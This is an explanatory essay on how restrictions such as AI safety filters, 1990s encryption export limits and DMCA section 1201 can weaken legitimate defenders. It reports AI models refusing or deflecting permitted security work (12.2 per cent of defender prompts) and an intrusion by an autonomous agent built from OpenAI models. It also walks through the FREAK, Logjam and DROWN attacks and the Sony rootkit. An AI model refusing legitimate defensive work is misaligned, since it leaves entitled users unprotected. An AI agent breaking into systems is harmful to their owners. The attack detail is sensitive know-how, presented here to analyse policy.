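# When safety restrictions weaken the protection of legitimate users

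## How a restriction can weaken the people it is meant to protect

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security team asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

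The filters were a *restriction*, meaning any law, product limit, access rule or filter meant to keep a capability from people who would misuse it. The people at Hugging Face were *defenders*, a term for anyone who protects systems or people, from a professional incident responder to a developer checking their own code. Restrictions cause problems because many capabilities in computer security are *dual-use*, useful for both attack and defence. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. The user might be a criminal or a security professional looking for the network's weak points.

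*Protection loss* is the safety that legitimate users lose because of a restriction. *Substitution* occurs when a blocked user, attacker or defender, switches to another tool, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. A restriction's *net effect*, which can be positive or negative, is the harm it prevents minus the protection loss and any new harm that substitution causes. Anderljung and Hazell call the underlying tension the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and argue that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones.

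GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its files, run them and alter them without the provider's control. Hugging Face first tried *hosted models*, which run on their provider's computers, where the provider can filter and log their use or withdraw them. Open weights are less open in practice because, as *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out, users need enough hardware to run a model, and most can run only small ones.

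A *refusal* is a model's failure to do what a user asked, whether the model declines or a filter blocks the request. The filter is often a *classifier*, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Some refusals are easy to miss. Besides outright refusals, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) counts deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, and generic answers that leave out anything the user could act on.

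### Five routes to protection loss

A restriction does the broadest damage when it weakens a product that everyone shares. A weakness that lets an intelligence agency read a foreign target's messages also lets anyone else with the same skill read them, and it exposes other users of the product who have never heard of the rule. In the 1990s, US law generally allowed companies to export encryption only with short keys. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still force many ordinary web connections to use keys that short.

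A restriction on one group of users can also make a tool unavailable to everyone, if the provider sees no other way to comply. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the AI company Anthropic's leading models. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, and access returned about three weeks later (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*).

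Fear of the law can lead people to abandon research or withhold the results, which leaves the flaw in the product for someone else to find. In 2001, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken a system for protecting digital video but would not publish the details, because he feared legal action under US copyright law.

Restrictions can also block legitimate requests. Defenders take malware apart, study exploits and scan their own networks for holes, as Campbell (2026) notes in a plain-language summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*. Their prompts therefore read much like an attacker's. For their study of refusals, Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 per cent of them.

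A blocked user may also move to a tool with fewer protections. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, says in InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that refusals push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. The effect on safety depends on what the user gives up. *The safety penalty* (2026), an opinion piece from Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, strongly criticises provider guardrails in security work but accepts that they can help control AI agents. A team that switches to an unfiltered model has to provide that control itself. But Hugging Face considered it a benefit that the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, never left its own machines.

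### Why attackers and defenders feel the same rule differently

An attacker has already decided to break the law, so one more rule changes little. According to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a well-funded adversary denied access to a model can steal its files, train a copy on the hosted version's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign release. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks many attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models, where dedicated teams watch for them and block them, when open-weight models are only a few months behind.

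Someone who protects a hospital's network cannot do any of the illegal things on Commey's list. The legal alternatives are slow, because an employee may need the employer's approval and a review of the hospital's contracts before putting even one log file into an unfamiliar program. Running a model in-house requires specialised staff and expensive chips, and Cisco Talos says the wait for the chips is months long.

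Asking the provider for an exemption has its own drawbacks. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes how Anthropic's coding tool found a small security flaw in the engineer's own product, with a one-line fix, and how a safeguard then stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, provide an identity document and give up any special terms on data retention, with no guarantee of approval. This is one angry person's account, but conditions like these bind only people who intend to follow the rules.

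Commey represents the asymmetry mathematically, assuming that a laboratory withholds a dual-use AI model and that each group of outsiders finds an adequate substitute at random, at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that a group has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, the adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of holding a substitute and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. Immediate release would have given both groups certain access, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, the defenders lose more from a year of withholding.

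Those rates are unmeasured assumptions, and the conclusion holds only where defenders switch tools more slowly than attackers. Large defenders may not be slower; Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open-weight models, switched tools in the middle of an incident. The argument is much stronger for a small firm with one overworked administrator, and for capabilities where the substitute is nearly as good as the original. If open-weight models trail the best hosted models by several months, restricting the hosted models still denies attackers some capability during that time.

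### When a modest obstacle is enough

The result reverses for people who have almost no chance of finding a substitute on their own (λ close to zero). They are very unlikely to get the capability while the laboratory withholds it, so release raises their chance by nearly the full 100 points. Commey calls these people opportunistic adversaries, and their number grows as access gets cheaper.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies websites that rent out DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with unwanted traffic to knock it offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars, customers need almost no skill, and many of them wrongly believe that the attacks are legal. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people who looked for such services that they would be breaking the law. The adverts cost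 a few thousand pounds and did not block access to the services. Yet according to earlier research cited in the paper, demand for attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

The effects of heavier measures did not last any longer. Police forces seized 49 of the sites' domains in December 2022 and 13 more the following May. Over half of the sites from the first wave returned, after a median of one day, and the fall in attacks worldwide lasted about six weeks at most. But the revived sites lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, and even a day's outage can matter to a customer who needs the service immediately, such as a teenager who wants to knock that morning's online exam offline.

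Criminologists have tested whether blocked offenders go elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it happens. Crime moved in 26 per cent of 574 observations, and the benefit spread beyond the project's target in 27 per cent. Where crime did move, the amount displaced was on average smaller than the amount prevented. These results count against the claim that substitution is inevitable, but the numbers may not apply to software, where switching tools can take an afternoon.

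For AI, the most direct evidence comes from cybercrime forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) analysed posts up to December 2025 and report "compelling evidence" that guardrails hinder novices. Ways around the guardrails had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week, and open-weight alternatives were slower and worse. But the novices in those posts gained little from using AI for hacking even when they had access to it, so it is hard to say how much crime the guardrails prevented, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones they were using.

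The severity of the possible harm matters as well as the numbers involved. Anderljung and Hazell consider AI systems that could design new toxins, which are difficult to defend against and where one successful attack could be terrible. They think reducing the number of people with this capability is worthwhile even if some determined group trains its own system.

### The world with the restriction and the world without it

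The British adverts show why a restriction should be judged against what would have happened without it over the same period. The UK figures stayed flat while those in other countries rose. That rise gave a rough idea of what would have happened in Britain without the adverts. Compared with it, the flat UK figures were a success, though on their own they would have looked like a failure. Comparing figures from before and after a restriction is not enough, because attackers and defenders both get better tools in the meantime.

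The comparison also has to include everyone the restriction affects. Without filters on hosted models, Hugging Face's team would have avoided a blocked request and a change of tools. It is uncertain how much the switch slowed the team. Cisco Talos writes that it delayed the response, whereas Hugging Face mentions no delay and says that AI let it finish in hours an analysis that usually takes days. The intruder would probably have behaved the same way without the filters, because it consisted of OpenAI's own models in an internal test that OpenAI (2026) had deliberately run without its usual classifiers. But removing the filters would also have served everyone they turned away that month, and the incident doesn't show what those people wanted. Hugging Face also said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

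A restriction can hurt some defenders without doing net harm. Spam filters block some genuine messages, sometimes important ones, and counting only those messages would make the filters look harmful. But Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that internet users would meet 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in fighting it. The same caution applies to Commey's result about delay. Even where sophisticated attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, withholding a model can still be the better choice, because it hinders opportunistic attackers and because nobody can recall a model's files after release. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and each performs best under some set of assumptions.

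The harm a restriction prevents is hard to compare with the harm it causes, because the evidence for each is different. Developers know immediately when they are refused and may complain publicly, but would-be attackers who give up rarely say so. Some lost protection is just as hard to see, such as when a researcher is too frightened to report a flaw. Policymakers usually have to act before much of this evidence exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

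## Encryption export limits and the attacks they made possible, 1992 to 2016

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the 1990s the United States limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad, so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. The government used export controls again in 2026, for Anthropic's models, but the encryption rules are old enough that their side effects have appeared. Most of the encryption limits were lifted by 2000, but the worst weaknesses they left behind became known only in 2015 and 2016.

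### Strong encryption as a munition

US law had two lists of sensitive exports. The State Department's Munitions List covered military goods, and the Commerce Department's Commerce Control List covered goods with both civilian and military uses. Encryption that kept messages secret was on the Munitions List unless an exception applied. The State Department could take as long as it liked over a licence, refuse it on very general grounds and never have to defend the refusal in court, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide and needed a specific reason to refuse. Once a product was on the Commerce list, the company could usually sell it abroad without further review.

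In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on conditions for moving mass-market software to the easier list. The software had to use one of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key. If it used public-key encryption to exchange that key, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. Neither users nor other programs could be allowed to alter the encryption. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, and the company had to return the correct encrypted result. Encryption with keys kept short to meet these rules became known as *export-grade encryption*.

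In a secure web connection, the 512-bit limit applied to the website's public key, usually an RSA key, and the 40-bit limit applied to the symmetric key that protected the page itself. Anyone could encrypt a message with the public key, but only the website could decrypt it. The browser used the public key to send the website a secret, and both sides turned that secret into the symmetric key, which both encrypted and decrypted the data that followed. An eavesdropper who broke either key could read the page.

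The rules allowed encryption of any strength in products built only for banking, and the State Department generally gave licences for strong encryption to banks and to US-controlled firms abroad for their own use. These exceptions were an early form of *vetted access*, meaning fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Americans needed permission only to export encryption tools, and could use any encryption at home and send encrypted messages abroad.

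Large companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, had a US edition with 128-bit symmetric keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys and 512-bit RSA. Microsoft did much the same with Internet Explorer. Americans had to confirm that they were eligible before downloading the strong edition, and many used the international one instead. Smaller companies often could not afford to make a second version. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption, points out that these companies' US customers could then get only the weak encryption meant for foreigners.

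### How long a 40-bit key lasted

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

RSA keys have to be much longer because an attacker can break them without guessing. The public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. In 1994, cryptographers who had just factored a slightly shorter number warned that any organisation with a few million dollars and some patience could break a 512-bit key. Researchers first publicly broke one in 1999.

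The symmetric keys fell sooner, in a series of public challenges:

| Date | Key | Who broke it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4, from a Netscape session | Damien Doligez, with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers in France | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | Ian Goldberg, with about 250 workstations at Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56-bit DES | DESCHALL, a group of internet volunteers | 96 days |
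| February 1998 | 56-bit DES | distributed.net, another volunteer network | about 40 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, with a machine that cost under $250,000 | 56 hours |

DES, the US government's own encryption standard at the time, has 65,536 times as many keys as a 40-bit cipher. The 1998 machine needed about nine days to try every DES key. At the same rate, it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. By then, a 40-bit key could still stop a curious colleague, but it offered little protection against a well-funded criminal group.

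### The government's case and the 1996 report

According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose access to foreign communications as more people encrypted them, and export controls were meant to delay this. The controls also gave the government information about the industry, because companies had to explain their encryption products to the authorities before exporting them. Licensing decisions influenced what companies chose to build.

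The delay mattered more than it may seem, because most people use the encryption that comes with their software. A foreign official or a drug trafficker could look for something stronger, but many would not bother, and their communications stayed readable as long as ordinary products were weak.

The police also worried that when they tapped a suspect's telephone with a court order, strong encryption would leave them with a recording they couldn't understand. The Council's example is a conversation between two terrorists who plan to bomb a building. The government tried to solve this problem with *key escrow*, in which someone else keeps a copy of every key for the authorities. Its first attempt, in 1993, was the Clipper Chip, a telephone encryption chip whose keys the government would hold. The plan collapsed after the public opposed it and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in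 the design in 1994. Officials then offered to relax the export limits for companies that accepted escrow in their software.

Thirteen of the Council committee's 16 members had security clearance to examine the secret part of the government's case. They decided that the classified details mattered in particular operations but were not essential to the general policy debate. The committee treated both sides' interests as legitimate and concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. Encryption could itself prevent crimes such as the theft of trade secrets and credit card numbers, and help protect banks and the power grid.

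The committee did find that the export controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the spread of encryption abroad, although they could slow only the spread of products, not of the knowledge needed to make them. The controls also unintentionally reduced the supply of strong encryption products to American businesses, leaving them less protected. The committee, which had access to the secret evidence, acknowledged this while the rules were still in force.

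The NRC committee's recommendations, which Gilmore (1996) reproduced in *NRC Cryptography Report* for a mailing list of privacy activists, were cautious. The committee said that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that export controls should be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". As a first step, it wanted products with 56-bit DES to be easy to export. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke DES in 56 hours. Any fixed key length would soon become inadequate, including one that a well-informed committee had considered good enough for most businesses.

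### Why the government gave up most of the limits

The most damaging argument against the rules was probably that foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere. Kehl and colleagues cite a June 1999 survey by George Washington University that counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, the products were about as good as American ones. Buyers switched to them on a large scale, which sent business to companies that the US government could not supervise. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, projected that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. This projection helped bring the software industry and civil-liberties groups together.

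Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Congress that criminals, terrorists and rogue governments could get the strongest encryption, while ordinary people had only weak encryption in their mass-market products. He was right about what was available, but criminals weren't necessarily using strong encryption, and the government was counting on those who didn't use it.

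The rules were also hard to apply sensibly. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk containing the book's source code. Karn and others went to court, arguing that code is speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The rulings were mixed. In Congress, a bill to lift most of the restrictions eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives.

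The Clinton administration loosened the export limits in stages. An executive order in November 1996 moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. In September 1998 the government allowed companies to export 56-bit products without a licence and stopped asking them for escrow plans in return. A year later it announced that it would drop nearly all limits on retail products of any key length. The new regulations took effect in January 2000 but kept controls on some sales, including those to sanctioned countries and foreign governments.

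### Why the weak modes stayed in web software

Netscape designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the protocol that protected web connections, while the limits were in force. An international browser had to be able to connect to an American website, so the protocol lets the two sides negotiate which encryption to use. The browser first sends a list of the *cipher suites* it supports, each a combination of encryption methods, and the server picks one. Some of these suites were export-grade. In 1999 the internet's standards body published Transport Layer Security (TLS), a successor to SSL, and its first version still included the export suites. When the standards body published the next version in 2006, it told developers to stop using them.

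That instruction did not remove any code. Some old programs still depended on export mode, according to *FREAK Attack*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP). Server operators were usually advised to support every cipher so that old browsers would not fail, according to Adrian's slides, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. This seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer asked for the export suites, and a server that supported both export and strong suites would choose a strong one.

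A *downgrade attack* tricks two parties that both support strong encryption into using something weaker. The designers of SSL and TLS added a check against this. At the end of the opening exchange, called the handshake, each side sends a value calculated from all the messages it has seen and from the newly agreed secret. If someone has altered a message on the way, the values don't match and the connection fails. But an attacker who can work out the secret before the handshake finishes can forge this value too, and export-grade keys had become weak enough to make this possible.

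### FREAK, step by step

Researchers announced FREAK, short for "Factoring attack on RSA-EXPORT Keys", in March 2015. Their paper, *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, journal version 2017), describes an attacker who sits between a browser and a website, such as the operator of a wireless network or an internet provider.

1. **The altered opening message.** The browser sends its list of cipher suites unencrypted, and the list includes ordinary RSA but no export suites. The attacker stops this message and sends the server a different one, which asks for export RSA.
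2. **The 512-bit key.** The server agrees. It sends its genuine certificate, which contains its full-length public key, and then a temporary 512-bit RSA key with a valid signature. The attacker edits the reply so that the server appears to have chosen ordinary RSA, and forwards the rest.
3. **The browser's mistake.** In ordinary RSA the server never sends a temporary key, so the browser should end the connection at this point. Browsers with the bug accepted the message and replaced the strong key from the certificate with the weak one.
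4. **The factoring.** The browser encrypts its secret with the 512-bit key. If the secret is m, it sends c = mᵉ mod N, where e and N are public and N is the product of two primes, p and q. An attacker who has found p and q can calculate the private exponent d, for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). The secret is then m = cᵈ mod N.
5. **The forged session.** From the secret, the attacker calculates the session keys and the final check value that the browser expects from the server. The browser treats the connection as secure, but the attacker is now posing as the website, and can read what the user types and choose what the user sees.

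The factoring took hours, and a browser's connection attempt would time out long before it finished. But generating a new RSA key for every visitor took a lot of computation, so many servers made one export key and reused it. Edge (2015) reports in *The FREAK crypto downgrade attack* that Apache, a widely used web server program, kept the same key until someone restarted it. An attacker could collect the key, break it overnight and impersonate the site for days. According to Edge, breaking a key took about seven hours on Amazon's rented computers and cost $104.

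Beurdouche and colleagues cite internet-wide scans in which more than 25 per cent of servers for secure web pages still supported export RSA. Adrian gives 36.7 per cent for servers with certificates that browsers trust, and the Princeton post estimates that about 12 per cent of popular sites were vulnerable. These figures overstate the number of connections at risk, because the attack also needed a browser with the bug. Such browsers were common in March 2015 and included Safari, Chrome, Internet Explorer and the standard Android browser.

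### Logjam and DROWN

Logjam, announced in May 2015, works in nearly the same way but attacks a different method of agreeing on a key, called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The two sides share a large prime p and a number g. The server picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p, the browser picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, and both can then calculate gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper has to recover a or b from the values sent. This is called the discrete logarithm problem, and it is very hard when p is large, but export rules limited p to 512 bits.

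FREAK relied on a bug in the browser, but Logjam worked against browsers that followed the standard correctly. The server signs the numbers it sends, but the signature doesn't cover the choice of cipher suite, and an export message has the same form as an ordinary one. A browser therefore could not recognise the downgrade, and could only protect itself by refusing all short primes.

Most of the work in solving a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same primes. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a later version of their 2015 paper, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found that 8.4 per cent of HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable, and that two primes accounted for 92 per cent of these. They ran computations for a week on each prime, using about 89,000 processor-core hours for one of them. After that, they could break an individual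 connection in a median of 70 seconds.

The DROWN attack followed in March 2016. It can expose people whose browsers never use export encryption, even when nobody has tampered with their connections. It exploits SSLv2, a version of SSL from 1995 that experts had considered broken almost from the start. If a server still accepts SSLv2, or shares its RSA key with another server that does, an attacker can use SSLv2 to decrypt the first server's modern TLS traffic.

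The attacker records about 1,000 ordinary TLS connections, each containing a secret that the browser encrypted with the server's RSA key. The attacker then sends altered copies of these encrypted secrets to the SSLv2 server over about 40,000 connections. The server decrypts each copy and immediately replies with data encrypted under a key that depends on the result. In export mode only 40 bits of that key are secret, so the attacker can try every possibility. This reveals whether the altered copy had a valid format and, if so, some of its bytes. Each valid copy narrows the possible values of the original secret until only one remains.

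In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) carried out this attack in under eight hours, using $440 of rented computing. The attack decrypts only about one in 1,000 recorded connections, but a single connection may contain a password. They found that 33 per cent of all secure web servers, about 11.5 million, were vulnerable. Only 17 per cent of all secure web servers accepted SSLv2 themselves; the other vulnerable servers shared a key with another service that did, often a mail server.

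A bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many servers use, allowed a much faster version of the attack. This version took less than a minute on one ordinary processor and affected 26 per cent of secure web servers.

### How much of the harm came from the rules

Adrian, who worked on both Logjam and DROWN, argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before Netscape's engineers drafted the third version of SSL. That is hard to dispute, since without the rules there would have been no export mode to fall back to. But FREAK also required a programming error, which Firefox's encryption library did not have. The team that discovered FREAK tested eight TLS libraries and found serious flaws in six. Some of these had nothing to do with export rules and would have endangered people without them. For example, an attacker could impersonate any website to a program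 that used Java's library by leaving out most of the handshake, and the program would then accept unencrypted data as secure.

The export rules made errors like the one behind FREAK more likely, because programmers had to combine the export handshake with the ordinary one in the same code. Each handshake worked correctly on its own, and the mistake in FREAK came from the way they were combined.

The export rules are more to blame for Logjam, because the browsers had no bug. The protocol's designers should have had the server sign its choice of cipher suite, but the omission would have been much less dangerous if every available option had been strong. The blame for DROWN is more divided. The eight-hour attack depends on 40-bit keys, but also on operators who had left SSLv2, a badly insecure protocol, running for twenty years. The one-minute version doesn't need weak keys. It exploits the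 way OpenSSL handled the unencrypted part of a key, though SSLv2 had that part only because of the export suites. A further OpenSSL bug let attackers select export ciphers even on servers whose administrators had disabled them, so some properly maintained servers were still exposed.

Neglect is a large part of why the danger lasted so long. In the week after the FREAK announcement, support for export RSA among servers with trusted certificates fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent, and a year later it was 1.8 per cent. Most operators could evidently have dropped export RSA at any time in the previous fifteen years with little trouble. DROWN was slower to clear up, as the share of all secure web servers that were vulnerable fell only from 33 to 28 per cent in the first 25 days. Some operators were still choosing 512-bit RSA keys in 2015 for signing email and internet address records, where no export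 rule had ever required them.

The exposure of 2015 was partly the fault of the export policy, which had ended in 2000, and partly the fault of the people who failed to remove the weakened encryption afterward. Old software tends to stay in use for decades. A government that requires a weakness in a worldwide standard should expect the weakness to outlast the law, because it can't update everyone's servers when it repeals the law.

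The export rules also weakened protection for Americans. In the 1990s, Americans were exposed if they used the international version of a browser or bought from a company that sold the same version at home and abroad. By 2015, exposure no longer depended on nationality, because a server that still supported export mode would use it for any connection that requested it, and an attacker on an American's wireless network could make that request. The sites vulnerable on the day FREAK was announced included American Express, the US government's jobs site and the public website of the National Security Agency (NSA), whose access to foreign messages the rules had been meant to protect.

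The number of people harmed as a result is unknown. The papers on the three attacks report measurements of vulnerable servers and successful demonstrations, but no victims. According to *The SSL DROWN Attack* (2017), a course blog, nobody had yet discovered a real attack that used DROWN. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because users would not have noticed an attacker recording their traffic, and the server's owner would have had to find the probing connections in old logs.

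### What the intelligence agencies gained

The benefit is even harder to measure. The Council found that the controls slowed the spread of encryption abroad, which implies that some foreign messages remained readable for longer. There is no public record of how many there were, whose they were, or whether any of them helped to prevent an attack. The Economic Strategy Institute declared in 1998 that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security", but it was an outside group with no access to the agencies' files, and agencies try to keep successful eavesdropping secret.

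The documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 don't settle the matter. Some describe a system for decrypting the traffic of virtual private networks, which companies use to connect their offices over the internet. Adrian and colleagues think the descriptions fit an agency that can break Diffie-Hellman with a widely shared 1,024-bit prime, though they accept that the NSA may have used another method. They estimate that special hardware to prepare the attack on one such prime per year would cost about $13 million, which is little for an agency of that size. If they are right, the NSA used its mathematicians and budget to read traffic protected by keys twice as long as the export limit. That would weaken the case that the agency needed export limits in the long run, but it is little guide to the 1990s, when the limits were in force and computers were far slower.

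The committee's 13 cleared members were best placed to compare the benefit of the export limits with the damage. They saw the classified evidence in 1996 and still recommended looser rules, nearly twenty years before anyone knew about FREAK, Logjam or DROWN.

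## Copy protection and the law against breaking it, since 1998

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which became US law in October 1998, made it illegal to break the digital locks on films, music and software. Congress meant to stop piracy, but the ban also applied to people who broke a lock to find out whether the product was safe.

*Digital rights management* (DRM) is technology that controls what a buyer can do with a digital work, such as how many times they can copy an album. Publishers usually encrypt the work and give the keys only to approved players. They could not do this with music CDs, because ordinary CD players can play only unencrypted sound. A record company that wanted to stop people copying CDs on a computer had to interfere with the computer instead.

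### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of US copyright law generally makes it unlawful to "circumvent" a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress added it to give copyright owners more protection as their works became digital, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2024). A law firm's guide, *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), explains that breaking the lock can be illegal even if the person never infringes copyright. Software is copyrighted too, so the section also covers locks on the programs in cars, pacemakers and voting machines. A separate part bans supplying tools for breaking locks, which raises the same difficulty as the broader laws on hacking tools.

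Congress included an exception for security testing, but a researcher could not easily rely on it. The tester needs permission from the owner or operator of the computer, and loses the exception if the work breaks any other law. Courts also have to consider whether the tester used the findings solely to improve the owner's security or gave them directly to the product's developer. Someone who buys a product, finds a flaw and warns the public has done neither. Another exception, for encryption research, requires the researcher to ask for permission first, and a company that expects embarrassing results has little reason to give it.

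Copyright owners can sue over violations, and a wilful violation for commercial or private financial gain is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

### The SDMI challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to break the technologies it was considering for protecting music. These included *watermarks*, inaudible signals hidden in a recording that determine how a player handles it. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues broke the watermarking. They planned to present their results at an April 2001 conference, but withdrew the paper after a lawyer for the RIAA, the record industry's trade association, warned that publication could expose them to legal action under the DMCA.

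Felten asked a court to declare the research lawful. In a comment to the Copyright Office, Felten and Halderman (2005) said the court dismissed the case only after the RIAA stated that it did not intend to sue. The team published the paper in August 2001, about four months late because of the threat. Listeners lost little protection from the delay, because a weak watermark mainly threatened record companies' income. Four years later, however, similar fears delayed the disclosure of a flaw on listeners' own computers.

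### What Sony BMG's discs installed

In 2005 Sony BMG, the world's second-largest record company, was selling CDs with one of two copy-protection programs, XCP or MediaMax. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (Halderman and Felten, 2006) analyzes both. XCP, made by the British company First4Internet, was on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs. MediaMax, made by SunnComm, was on 37 Sony BMG titles and over 20 million discs.

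When a buyer put an XCP disc into a Windows computer, Windows started the installer automatically. The installer showed a licence agreement while it looked for nearly 200 programs that could copy CDs. If one was still running after a 30-second warning, the installer ejected the disc. If the buyer accepted the licence, the installer added drivers that sat between the CD drive and every other program. Sony BMG's player could read the music and typically burn three copies of the album, but any other program that tried to read the music got random noise.

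A user could have removed these drivers with ordinary system tools, so XCP also installed a *rootkit*, software that hides other software from the computer's owner. Programs list files and running processes by calling Windows functions. The rootkit altered four of these functions to omit anything whose name began with `$sys$`, including XCP's own files.

The rootkit hid any program whose name began with that prefix, no matter who wrote it. Malware normally needs administrator rights to install a rootkit, but on a computer with XCP it could hide without them by putting those five characters at the start of its name. Halderman and Felten cite two Trojan horses, malicious programs disguised as harmless ones, that were already using the prefix to hide.

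MediaMax copied almost twelve megabytes of files onto the computer before showing the licence, and left them there even if the buyer refused it. It had no rootkit, but researchers at the security company iSEC Partners discovered that any user of the computer could alter those files. Someone with a limited guest account could replace one with malicious code, which would run with nearly full control of the machine the next time the owner played a MediaMax disc. The first patch for this flaw could also trigger the planted code.

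Both programs also contacted a company web server whenever someone played a protected disc and sent a code identifying the album. The vendors had said they collected no such information.

### The uninstaller

Sony BMG did not include an uninstaller on the discs. To get one for XCP, a customer had to fill in a web form, wait days for an email, fill in another form, install a small program and wait for a second email. The small program was an ActiveX control, a type of add-on that web pages could run inside Microsoft's browser. It could download code from a web address and run it, which was how it was supposed to remove XCP.

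The control did not check who supplied the address or whether the code came from First4Internet. Any website the customer visited later could make the control download and run any program, with no warning from the browser. The control stayed on the computer after XCP was removed. It was also there if the customer gave up halfway through the removal, because it was installed before the final step. A customer who removed the rootkit could therefore end up more exposed than before, since an attacker now needed only to get them to open a web page.

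SunnComm's uninstaller for MediaMax had the same flaw. Halderman and Felten think both vendors avoided an ordinary downloadable uninstaller so they could change or cancel it later. The vendors wanted their software on as many computers as possible because a large installed base helped them sell it to other record labels.

### Who knew, and when

The security expert Mark Russinovich revealed the rootkit on his blog on 31 October 2005. The Finnish antivirus company F-Secure had already warned Sony BMG about it on 4 October, as Mulligan and Perzanowski (2007) recount in *The Magnificence of the Disaster*. Felten and his doctoral student Alex Halderman had by then also known about problems with XCP for almost a month. They told the Copyright Office that they had delayed publishing to consult lawyers, and that this left millions of people at risk for weeks longer than necessary.

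Felten and Halderman had reason to be careful. Felten had been involved in the SDMI dispute, and in 2003 SunnComm had threatened Halderman with legal action over an academic paper about an earlier version of MediaMax. SunnComm withdrew the threat after heavy public criticism.

The delay probably mattered, because private warnings had not worked. Sony BMG treated F-Secure's message as routine and took no visible action until Russinovich's post, then announced a recall about two weeks later. If Felten and Halderman had published in early October, the recall might have come several weeks sooner. But malware that used the rootkit began to spread within days of the disclosure, so an earlier announcement would also have informed criminals earlier. The discs had also been on sale for months before any of these researchers noticed the problem, which accounts for more of the exposure than the law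 does.

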